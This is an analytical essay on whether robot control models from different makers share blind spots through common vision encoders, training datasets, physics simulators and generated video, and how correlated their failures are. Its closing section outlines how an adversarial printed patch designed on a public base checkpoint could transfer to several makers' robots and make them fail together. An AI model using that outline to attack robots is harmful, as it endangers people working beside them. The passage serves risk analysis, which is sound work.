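MultiMon's examples caused failures in every multimodal system the researchers tested, which they attributed to the systems' likely shared use of CLIP. That explanation looks less complete after their follow-up, in which they tried 27 of their published examples on DeepFloyd, which uses a different text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder was proprietary. About 70% still caused failures. Shared training data might explain this, or the sentences may simply be difficult. The study also examined how systems process text, so it applies to robots' vision only by analogy. But one of its practical warnings is relevant to robots as well. Correcting CLIP alone would not repair the systems that use it, because developers would have to retrain most of them on the corrected encoder.

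### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and other researchers then applied the idea to images in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represented as nearly identical (a similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 represented as clearly different (below 0.6), and called these "CLIP-blind pairs". They wrote 300 easy questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and counted a pair as correct only if a model answered both of its questions correctly. People averaged 95.7%. Guessing would give 25%. Most of the models scored below that, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

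The errors fell into nine groups, including orientation, counting, position and viewpoint. Larger encoders with more training data clearly improved on only two, colour and the state of an object. In a related matching test, SigLIP got about 38% of pairs right overall and CLIP got 19%, but SigLIP scored only 27% on orientation and 20% on position, which both matter a great deal for controlling a robot hand. Models that used CLIP as their encoder tended to be weak in the same groups as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are based on only nine groups and could partly reflect that some kinds of question are harder for any model.

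Adding DINOv2 to CLIP helped, and OpenVLA's pairing of DINOv2 with SigLIP follows a similar logic. But the test favoured this remedy, because it used image pairs chosen for being ones DINOv2 could tell apart. That selection excluded scenes that both encoders confuse, and a robot using both would still be vulnerable to errors in those scenes.

### Is the detail lost or just unused?

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) found that much of the missing detail was already in the encoder. It compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions using the same CLIP encoder with its weights frozen. In one test, a model had to match two photos to captions that differed only in "left" and "right". CLIP matched both photos correctly in 1.9% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 93.2%.

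The difference comes mostly from which of the encoder's outputs each model uses. CLIP reduces an image to one summary vector before comparing it with a caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate vector for each of 576 patches of the image. A version of LLaVA-1.5 retrained with only the summary scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for an equivalent version with all the patches. Robot models generally use patches too. SmolVLA receives 64 vectors per image and π0.5 receives 256. So a robot model may be able to distinguish two images that have nearly the same CLIP summary.

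Newer encoders show much the same pattern. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten, including three sizes of SigLIP 2. They used the encoders' standard scores to choose which of two mirror-image photos fitted a caption about left and right. The encoders were right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead calculated the objects' positions from the same encoders' patch vectors, accuracy rose to between 89% and 99%. In a related test on ordinary, more cluttered photos, which are closer to what a kitchen robot has to deal with, accuracy was only 72% to 75%.

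A model can have the patches and still use them poorly. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran another left-right test in *Readout Blindness*, in which guessing gives 50%. SigLIP 2 got 50% using its standard score. LLaVA-1.5 got 66% and the much newer Qwen3.6 got 75%, measured by the probabilities they assigned to answers. Li, Koh and Du likewise found that their best model with the frozen CLIP encoder solved only half of the CLIP-blind pairs.

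The encoders' weaknesses also differ. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed an object named in a caption. CLIP scored the true caption higher than the altered one in about 95% of cases and SigLIP in only 47%, even though SigLIP had done better on CLIP-blind pairs. SigLIP 2 improved on SigLIP but still trailed CLIP. These results again come from standard scores, so they don't show what a robot could extract from the patches, but they suggest that switching encoders replaces some errors with others.

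None of these encoder tests involved a robot. Answering a left-right question also takes much less precision than grasping an object. A gripper can miss a glass by a centimetre even when the model correctly identifies which side of the tray the glass is on.

### Does fine-tuning remove an inherited weakness?

Adjusting the encoder during robot training can greatly improve performance. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with the encoder frozen and unfrozen, then tested them in simulation. Freezing the encoder cut success on one set of tasks from 55% to 13% with PaliGemma, the backbone that π0 uses, and from 47% to 26% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

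Researchers also tested whether the encoder only needed to adapt to simulated images. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its encoder and trained the model to control robots. Success rose from 28% to 46%, but there was almost no gain when they also froze the encoder during the first step. So the original encoder seems to present some information that robots need in a form that is hard to use, and training on robot movements partly fixes this.

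Other evidence supports freezing. *MAPS* found that it generally improved performance. NVIDIA said that freezing the backbone of GR00T N1.5, together with simplifying the connection between its encoder and language model, greatly improved how well the robot followed instructions. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on robot movements degraded visual knowledge the backbone already had. One possible reason for the disagreement is that *MAPS* used a model containing DINOv2, whose frozen features may already supply the geometry that Zhang and colleagues' models had to learn.

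Whether makers freeze or fine-tune a shared encoder affects how much their robots have in common. Two makers who freeze the same encoder keep it identical, but if both fine-tune it, each version may lose a different part of what the original could do. Success rates alone do not show how much the robots still share, because fine-tuning can double a robot's success rate and still leave its remaining errors in the scenes where other robots built on the same encoder fail.

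*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) describes a compromise in which a robot uses the output of two copies of the encoder, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy can supply details that the frozen one obscures. If several makers used this design with the same encoder, their robots would have identical frozen copies, but the trainable copies could differ.

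### More cameras and other sensors

A second camera can help a robot distinguish two scenes that the encoder confuses from one angle. If the glass stands directly behind a jug in one view, a camera on the wrist may show it clearly. With several cameras, the bottleneck argument applies only if the encoder confuses the scenes from every camera's angle. But in *GR00T N1*, all the camera images go through the same encoder, so extra cameras help more with a bad angle than with a material or pattern that the encoder handles badly from any angle. One cannot multiply the cameras' error rates, because their errors are not independent.

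A different sensor bypasses the encoder, although it may have its own difficulties, as depth cameras do with glass. In NVIDIA's apple-handling version of GR00T N1.7, the model receives only colour images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, so it has no depth or touch data. Joint readings may help more than one would expect. Zhang and colleagues noted that ThinkAct, a robot model that uses them, succeeded in 71% of one set of long simulated tasks, compared with 45% for a model with the same backbone and no joint readings. ThinkAct also had extra training by trial and error, so the readings may account for only part of the difference.

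Joint readings also give a robot no information about a glass it has not yet touched. If A's robot misses the glass on the patterned tray, its fingers close further than they could around a glass, and a suitably trained model could use that reading to try again. By the time joint readings could register the glass near B's robot, the robot has already knocked it off the counter.

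## Can shared data and simulators give rival robots the same blind spots?

Robot models with different weights and encoders may still have learned from the same recordings or in the same simulator. Shared data can lead to a shared error, at least in research models. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently reached for a Coke can instead. The evidence on simulators is more indirect. Researchers have found that simulators' physics errors carry over into benchmark scores and demonstrations, but it is still an inference that they lead competing products to share an error.

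### The datasets that keep recurring

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, Physical Intelligence's π0 and the university-led OpenVLA all used data from Open X-Embodiment. Developers also copy each other's selections from it. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) reuses a list of 27 datasets from the OpenVLA paper, and the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) starts from the selection used for OpenVLA and an earlier model, Octo.

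The main datasets are large, but each is narrow in some way. The figures below come from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), *DROID* (2024), *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), *OXE-AugE* by Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025), and NVIDIA's announcement of GR00T N1.7.

| Collection | Contents | Where it is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million recordings from 34 laboratories and 22 types of robot | Four robots supply over 85% of them; mostly picking up and placing; about 300 scenes in early 2024 |
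| BridgeData V2 | Over 50,000 recordings | 13 skills |
| DROID | 76,000 recordings, 86 skills, 564 scenes in 52 buildings | One robot arm, the Franka |
| AgiBot World | Over 1 million two-armed recordings | One robot body and camera layout |
| EgoScale (for GR00T N1.7) | 20,854 hours of first-person human video | Hours per setting not stated |

The shortage of different robot arms in training data affects models from more than one developer. Ji and colleagues edited existing recordings so that nine other robots appeared to do the same tasks. Fine-tuning on the edited recordings raised the success rates of both OpenVLA and π0 by 24% to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that were not in their training data. The two models probably had the same weakness, since the same recordings helped both.

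Rooms and backgrounds also vary too little. Even DROID is several orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary image collections by Xing and colleagues' measure, which exaggerates the gap because it rises exponentially with the differences between images. Still, narrow data leaves robots sensitive to their surroundings. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 50 real demonstrations per task. When they changed the background, tablecloth and lighting together, average success over seven tasks fell from 54% to 7% for one model and from 64% to 16% for the other.

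Human video covers far more settings. NVIDIA says the video for GR00T N1.7 includes factories, shops, healthcare and homes, but doesn't say how often a second person appears. A head-mounted camera mostly films the wearer's own hands, which stand in for the robot's, so the video may teach a model little about other people's hands.

According to Xing and colleagues, π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics mostly use more carefully controlled data instead of Open X-Embodiment. The mistake with the Coke can is therefore better evidence about open research models than about the newest commercial ones.

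### Why three models went for the can

Each part of Open X-Embodiment typically comes from one laboratory, with its own camera angle, background and tasks. A model can therefore guess the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues derive

strength of the link between viewpoint and task = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, added up in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. Adding more recordings of the same kind leaves C unchanged.

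They then tested this on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts and often performed the task it had learned from that viewpoint. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated that mistake. A maker could remove an inherited shortcut with fairly little data if it knew which shortcut to look for. Xing and colleagues could not identify the specific shortcuts that models learn from Open X-Embodiment as a whole.

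### People are missing from the recordings

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *HABIT* that DROID, BridgeData V2, Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World are built on the assumption that the robot acts alone in the workspace. They recorded 164 hours of robots working with people, then fine-tuned two models from rival suppliers, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on the same tasks with and without a person present. Both models collided less often when working next to a person if their training had included people.

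The recordings also had to show the right reaction. In an early version, the operators paused the robot when a person came close, and the trained robot often hit people. Once the operators pulled the robot's arms back instead, the robot learned to do the same.

This comes close to showing that two commercial suppliers share a blind spot. However, the fine-tuning data included no people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the problem came from the original training. There were also only 20 trials per condition, all with the same person.

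*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) found that people moving around nearby had no effect on the robots' performance as long as the workspace stayed clear. This seems to be evidence against shared blind spots, but a robot that works well with a bystander in view can still fail to react to a hand reaching for the same glass.

### From a physics error to a robot's movement

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move and touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one contact error in RoboTwin 2.0, which is used both as a benchmark and to generate training data. In the task, the robot has to place a can in a thin-walled basket.

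The RoboTwin benchmark uses NVIDIA's physics engine, PhysX, which represents surfaces as triangles. RoboTwin's version of PhysX treats triangles below a fixed size as faulty. In a task where a robot places a can in a basket, some triangles in the basket wall are below that limit. PhysX then calculates that the can is about 2 cm inside the wall when the two are not touching, and removes this false overlap in one 4-millisecond step. In one run, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the can flew out of the basket. The benchmark recorded a failure, although the robot had placed the can correctly.

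The same error affects demonstrations. RoboTwin's own scripted robot failed 22 times on this task. The can shot out in 16 of those runs, and 13 of those 16 succeeded when the researchers replayed them with a limit on how fast the engine separates objects. A generator that keeps only successful runs would discard these good placements. A model that learns by trial and error would get a failing score for the right movement, and might learn to drop objects from above instead of lowering them beside the wall. On a real robot, that habit could break a glass. Zhou and colleagues did not train models on the affected data, so these effects on trained robots are plausible but untested.

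The resulting bias may also be small. *MESA* (2026) examined MimicGen, a generator that tends to favour starting positions from which it can succeed, and found that no area of the table was over- or under-represented by more than about 15%.

Errors in the other direction may be more dangerous because they let bad movements through. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of an engine that treats contact as too soft, so a part slides into a tight hole where a real one would jam. The generator counts this as a success, and the model learns a movement that doesn't work. In *Imitating What Works* (2026), the simulated stirring task ignored collisions with the pot, which caused a large portion of the failures on the real robot.

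Two makers share such an error only if they use the same engine, or engines with the same simplification. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions in the basket. It flew out in 91% of them in PhysX and in 5% in MuJoCo, a rival engine from Google DeepMind. But MuJoCo has other problems. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a four-legged robot's feet slid in MuJoCo, while in NVIDIA's older Isaac Gym the same controller made the robot swing from side to side. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings nearly stopped the sliding but gave the feet unrealistic grip.

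A shared engine also makes errors easier to correct. PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller limit for faulty triangles, and using that limit cut the scripted robot's affected runs from 18 to 1. RoboTwin still used version 5.3.1, so the fix had not reached its users.

### Which rivals use the same tools?

Most robot-learning platforms build on an existing physics engine, as *ComFree-Sim* (2026) points out. The benchmarks LIBERO and RoboCasa run on MuJoCo. RoboTwin and ManiSkill run on PhysX, as does Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in its Isaac Sim simulator.

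Figure, 1X, Skild AI and Google DeepMind's partner Boston Dynamics all use NVIDIA's simulators or generated data, so robots that run rival control models are also developed with these tools.

The two main engines, PhysX and MuJoCo, may also be converging. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research jointly developed an open-source engine called Newton, which the Linux Foundation (2025) took on in September 2025. Newton incorporates MuJoCo-Warp, a faster version of MuJoCo, according to Electronic Specifier's *NVIDIA, Google DeepMind, Disney unveil Newton*. It works with both Isaac Lab and Google's MuJoCo Playground, and NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* presents it as Isaac Lab's next-generation engine. If laboratories switch to Newton, those that once got different contact errors from PhysX and MuJoCo could get the same ones.

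That outcome isn't certain, because Newton lets users choose among several methods of calculating contact, and NVIDIA still offers PhysX. When NVIDIA announced the beta release, the latest adopters it named were ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, Peking University, the robotics company Lightwheel and the simulation company Style3D, none of them a humanoid maker. Google DeepMind helped develop Newton, but that doesn't show that it trains Gemini Robotics in Newton.

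### Mistakes in synthetic video

NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video that developers can use as training data. A second model estimates which movements would have produced each clip, and the robot model trains on the clips and movements together. Jiang and colleagues found clips in which the gripper seemed to touch an object but was at the wrong depth. One showed the task succeeding, but the same movements failed in a physics simulator. Every robot model that trains on this clip can learn the same error and close the gripper in the wrong place.

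They also measured how much bad clips hurt performance. Using a fine-tuned version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, they generated clips for seven tasks and replayed the movements in simulation to see which ones worked. They then trained two quite different models, π0.5 and the simpler Diffusion Policy, on mixtures of good and bad clips. The table gives the average success rate on a real robot, over 20 attempts per task.

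| Share of clips that passed the replay | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% |
| 50% | 21% | 24% |

Both models did worse on every task when half the clips were bad. One generator's mistakes can therefore harm models that share no weights, though success rates don't show whether the two models failed in the same way. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared five video generators in *RoboProbe* and found that each broke the laws of physics in its own pattern, so makers that use different generators might inherit different errors.

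Filtering helps if it checks each video against the movements paired with it. *RoboCurate* (2026) found that this worked better than asking a vision-language model whether the video looked physically plausible, which was not enough. Jiang and colleagues replayed clips in a simulator, but this brings back the dependence on a physics engine, whose errors can pass a bad clip or reject a good one.

### How much do variety and real data correct?

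The usual reply is that developers can vary the simulation at random and add recordings from real robots. Both can help a great deal. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on raw simulation succeeded in 4% and 9% of real attempts. Models trained on generated clips that had passed the replay, plus a few real demonstrations, succeeded in 53% and 66%, about the same as with 50 real demonstrations per task. Varying the backgrounds and lighting in the clips helped in unfamiliar surroundings, where models trained on the varied clips succeeded in 36% and 49% of attempts, compared with 7% and 16% for those trained on real demonstrations alone.

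Other results are encouraging. In *JoyAI-Sim* (2026), the best model, trained on simulated and real data, succeeded in 85% of attempts in simulation and 90% on the real robot. In *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), adding filtered synthetic data raised π0.5's real-world success rate from 40% to 55% at pouring water and from 45% to 65% at pulling out a plug.

However, random variation can only cover what the simulator represents. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that most engines simplify soft materials, variable friction and contact at several points. If an engine treats a sponge as rigid, making it heavier or more slippery at random will never produce one that squashes. Similarly, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on altered images did not help with hardware faults that leave the camera image unchanged.

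Real data can also leave rival robots with the same blind spots. If two makers each record their own robots at work, their models will probably become less alike and share fewer errors. But if both record only in empty kitchens, neither model learns what to do when a cook reaches across the tray.

### Weaknesses that LIBERO never tests

Developers often compare their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Two models that both score 95% may share a serious weakness that none of the tasks reveals, and developers who choose designs by their scores have no reason to correct it.

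Altered versions of LIBERO have exposed several such weaknesses. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings, models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to zero. Some kept making the same grasping movement after an irrelevant object had replaced the target. Newer models may hold up better. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 97% on LIBERO and, without extra training, 80% on LIBERO-Plus, a different set of about 10,000 altered tasks.

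*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, under 22 kinds of disturbance. The models' average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view cut every model's success rate to less than half its normal level. Adding a distracting instruction cut two models' success rates to almost zero, while several others kept over 60% of their normal rates. The standard tasks had revealed neither the shared weakness to blocked views nor the models' different responses to distracting instructions.

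RoboTwin 2.0, VLABench and RoboCasa have a more basic omission. They contain no active people, as Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026) note in *HARP-Bench*. Their benchmark adds simulated people who hand over objects, do part of the job or get in the way. A scripted robot with full information about the scene succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the tasks were feasible. The best learned model, π0, succeeded in 19%, even after training on demonstrations with people present. It also collided with people more often than a simpler model that completed fewer tasks, so developers who look only at success rates could choose the more dangerous robot even when the benchmark includes people.

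## Do different models fail on the same tasks?

In one large comparison, models from rival developers failed on the same tasks about twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Much of that overlap comes from kinds of task that are hard for nearly every model, so it is weak evidence of a common origin. The evidence from language models is better because researchers have compared hundreds of them. Language models with the same developer or architecture repeat each other's mistakes somewhat more often. Nobody appears to have measured directly whether robots of different brands make the same errors because they share a base model.

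### Ten models, 157 tasks

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten general-purpose models that take in text or images and act through software tools. Their benchmark, Embodied Agent Arena, includes 157 simulated planning tasks, such as washing a bar of soap and putting it in the bath basin. OpenAI's Astra solved the most, with 126. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 110, including 11 that Astra failed, so together the two solved 137. The other eight models added only five more. None of the ten solved the remaining 15.

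Astra failed 31 tasks and Gemini 4 Argon failed 47. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be

157 × (31/157) × (47/157) ≈ 9.3

In fact there were 20. The same multiplication for all ten models predicts 0.14 tasks that everyone fails, against the actual 15.

However, multiplying the rates treats every task as equally hard. If 15 tasks were impossible and the rest were easy, every model would fail the same 15 even if the models had nothing in common. The arena takes its planning tasks from six older benchmarks that vary a lot in difficulty. Astra solved 20 of 21 tasks from VirtualHome but only 3 of 13 from HumanCLAW, in which the model steers a simulated body.

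One way to allow for this is to assume independence only within each benchmark, or within each of the 56 types of goal, such as heating an object. The observed numbers below come from the paper, and the expected numbers are calculated from its totals.

| | Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both fail | All ten models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, independent across all tasks | 9.3 | 0.14 |
| Expected, independent within each benchmark | 13.8 | 3.0 |
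| Expected, independent within each type of goal | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Observed | 20 | 15 |

Adjusting for the type of goal removes about three-quarters of the excess in both columns. This adjustment probably removes too much, because many types contain only one or two tasks, and when a type has a single task, the expected number always equals the observed number. Some types may also be hard for all ten models because of a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data.

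In HumanCLAW, eight of the 15 tasks that every model failed required the simulated body to sit on a target. The models did not all fail them in the same way. Anthropic's Fable never found the target. Astra got within 20 cm and issued the command to sit in five of the eight tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven, but the automatic check never counted either as seated. The check doesn't show which condition they missed, so a problem with the task itself may have contributed, as it did when RoboTwin's physics engine threw a correctly placed can out of the basket.

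Each model also attempted each planning task only once, so the models might solve some of the 15 on a second attempt. But single attempts can also hide a shared weakness. If two models each fail a task half the time, independently, they will both fail it in only a quarter of paired attempts.

Huang and colleagues repeated their perception tests, usually five times. Some weaknesses were specific to one model. Qwen-27B gave wrong answers to six of seven questions about a person's left and right in every run, while Gemini 4 Argon got all seven right every time. Other weaknesses were more widespread. When an object moved and the camera stayed still, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon never missed the movement in 50 attempts each. When the camera's view also changed a lot, Astra missed it 26 times and Gemini 4 Argon missed it 37 times. Qwen-27B missed it every time, with or without the change of view. This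 could matter for robots because their cameras often move with them.

Models with similar error rates can also make different errors. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen-397B both misjudged depth by about 30% on average. Gemini mostly got the scale wrong, consistently placing things too near. Correcting the scale cut its error to 6.5%, but cut Qwen's only to 20%. A robot relying on Gemini's estimates would tend to stop short when reaching for a glass, whereas Qwen's errors would be harder to predict.

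Very hard benchmarks reveal even less about shared weaknesses. In *RobotWorld* (2026), all the models together solved 21 of 84 robot tasks, with one attempt each. The 63 unsolved tasks mostly show what current models can't yet do.

### Where three VLAs break down

The arena's models are generalists that operate robots through tools. For VLAs, the best comparison is in *PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026), which tested π0.5, UniVLA and OpenVLA on the same 380 simulated LIBERO episodes, with the same starting positions. π0.5 failed 10 times, UniVLA 35 times and OpenVLA 110 times. *PACE-Bench* also reports how often one model succeeded where another failed, so we can calculate how often each pair failed together.

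| Pair | Expected if independent | Expected if independent within each of the four task sets | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and UniVLA | 0.9 | 1.4 | 4 |
| UniVLA and OpenVLA | 10.1 | 12.7 | 13 |
| π0.5 and OpenVLA | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3 |

Two of the three pairs failed together about as often as independent models would. In one of those two, π0.5 and OpenVLA, both models use SigLIP encoders, so having related encoders did not visibly increase joint failures in this test. The third pair, π0.5 and UniVLA, failed together more often than expected, but four episodes are too few to conclude much. These tasks are so easy for π0.5 that it hardly fails at all.

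Ta and Le also labelled each failure with the first required step that the robot did not complete. For all three models, that step was most often placing or inserting the object, which accounted for 50% of π0.5's failures, 40% of UniVLA's and 30% of OpenVLA's. The models differed more on the early steps. Failing to reach or touch the object accounted for 29% of OpenVLA's failures, 11% of UniVLA's and none of π0.5's. Once they had grasped an object, all three kept hold of it at least 98.5% of the time.

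If better models stop making the early mistakes, their remaining failures may concentrate in the same late steps. That would make the models look more alike, although two robots can fail to place a glass in different ways, such as letting go too early or missing the shelf. The failure labels are also approximate. They come from fixed rules that nobody has checked against human judgement and that could not classify 15% to 26% of the failures.

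### Four policies on one real arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four control models on a cheap real robot arm. They trained each model on the same 100 demonstrations per task and gave it 20 attempts at each of four tasks, for 320 attempts in total. Three are vision-language-action models (VLAs), and the fourth, ACT, learns by imitation and has no vision-language pretraining.

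| | π0.5 | Wall-X | SmolVLA | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 56% | 51% | 33% | 34% |
| Failed attempts with an unstable grasp | 91% | 100% | 93% | 94% |
| Failed attempts with repeated, useless movements | 91% | 100% | 94% | 92% |
| Failed attempts in which the robot lost track of the task | 46% | 62% | 70% | 98% |
| Errors from which the robot recovered | 31% | 21% | 3% | 6% |

The paper says each failed attempt got a single main label, but the percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they must include every problem seen in an attempt.

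All four models had unstable grasps and repeated movements. ACT is a useful control because it has no pretrained vision-language backbone. Its bad grasps can't have come from one, and the VLAs' bad grasps may not have either. More likely causes are the arm, which has imprecise motors and play in its joints, and the shared demonstrations.

The models differed more in how often they recovered from errors and in whether they lost track of the task, for example by carrying on as if they held an object after a failed grasp. π0.5 recovered from about ten times as large a share of its errors as SmolVLA did, even though both use SigLIP encoders, so the encoder doesn't determine everything a robot does after a mistake.

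The four models succeeded in only 3 of 80 attempts at a task in which the robot had to put a pink block on a plate and remove the other blocks. ACT lost track of the task in all 20 of its failures, but π0.5 did so in only 5 of its 18.

Robots can also learn habits from their training data, as the three models that reached for a Coke can did. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot began cleaning a dish instead.

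### What language models show about lineage

None of these robot studies compares closely related models with unrelated ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did so for language models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on one leaderboard, with 71 models, against 33% for random picking. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13%.

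Shared lineage helps explain this. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Agreement was far higher between very closely related models. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model, which builds on an earlier text model, gave the same wrong answer as a Llama 3.1 text model 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, agreed on 99.9% of their joint errors, although they knew of no public link between them. Nearly identical errors might therefore help reveal a common origin that robot suppliers have not disclosed.

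Accuracy mattered as well. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even with different developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They built on a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

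The score compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions. A refined version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The study compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that overlap rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

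Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 0.36 on the arena's planning tasks by the simpler formula. The three pairs of VLAs in *PACE-Bench* score 0.14, 0.05 and 0.00, in the order of the table above. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but nothing here suggests that current VLAs are as alike as leading language models.

Some other results are weaker than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But each error is a model's forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. An event that surprises them all therefore pushes their errors in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

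Some evidence also points against widespread hidden similarity. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill explained. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The remaining structure was marginal, and Ali linked it to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicate models. This suggests that very closely related models can account for much of an apparent pattern. It doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who asked a different question.

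### Does sharing a component cause the overlap?

*Picking on the Same Person* tested this more directly by building models with and without shared parts. It divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. On that measure, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would score about 2.2 on the arena's planning tasks.

In one experiment, pairs of image classifiers processed the same photos of celebrities; one detected earrings and the other necklaces. The setup resembles that of robot makers A and B, who adapt one model to different jobs. The researchers built some pairs on CLIP with its weights frozen, fine-tuned CLIP for others, and trained the rest from scratch. Relative to their error rates, the pairs trained from scratch failed together most, followed by the frozen pairs and then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers had expected the frozen pairs to rank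 first.

The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the same photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If that applies to robots, two makers who each train a model from scratch on the same narrow recordings could share more errors than two who start from the same broad foundation model, such as GR00T or π0.5.

Freezing still increased joint failure compared with fine-tuning, both for the photos and for texts classified with the language model RoBERTa. So robots whose makers freeze a shared backbone are probably more likely to fail together than those whose makers retrain it. The number of shared weights is a poor predictor of joint failure, though. One method left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, yet its models failed together about as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

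These results only partly apply to robots. I expect robots' errors to be less alike than language models' errors, for two reasons. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while an arm can miss a glass in many ways. A robot can also sometimes correct a bad start.

### The test that is missing

A direct test would give robots of several brands, all built on one base model, the same tasks in the same scenes and record which ones failed together. Three studies come close, but none reports which failures coincided. *Dream4ACT* (2026) ran a single checkpoint on four robot platforms, with two tasks common to all four and 20 attempts at each, and reports success rates. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) put identical models on a wheeled robot from Agilex and on a humanoid and a four-legged robot from Unitree, but its real-world runs were demonstrations with no count of failures. *LM-X* (2026) adapted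 GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 to four real robots and found average success rates of 51% and 36% over seven tasks.

The test would also need a robot with an unrelated model for comparison. If A's and B's robots failed together more often than either did with the third robot, after allowing for their failure rates, the shared model would be a likely cause. Twenty scenes would be too few. If two robots each failed in 10% of scenes, independently of each other, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.2 in 20 scenes and 10 in 1,000. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA both work with several humanoid makers, so they are better placed than most laboratories to run a test that large.

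## Can one attack work on robots from several makers?

In simulation, a pattern designed to mislead one robot model can also mislead models its designer never had access to. The effect tends to be strongest between models of the same lineage, although in two studies from November 2026 patterns also worked across model families. Physical trials so far have been small and have used research arms, so it is uncertain how well such an attack would work on commercial robots from different makers.

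### How a printed pattern misleads a robot

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model misread any scene it appears in. To design one, an attacker needs a copy of some model and uses software to adjust the pattern's colours until that model's internal description of the scene changes as much as possible. The attack does not change the robot's software, unlike a hidden trigger planted in a public checkpoint. Researchers tried similar patterns on car cameras years before trying them on robots.

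An attack transfers when it is designed against one model and also works on another. Makers A and B keep their fine-tuned weights private, but the checkpoint they both started from may be public. An attacker could use that checkpoint to design a patch, then stick copies on trays in the hospital and the hotel on the same morning. If the patch transferred to both robots, the attacker could make them fail together deliberately, whereas with the patterned tray they would have to meet the same trays by chance. The attacker may not need to know what the robots are doing. *UniTexture* (2026) found that a single textured object could disrupt one model across different instructions and scenes.

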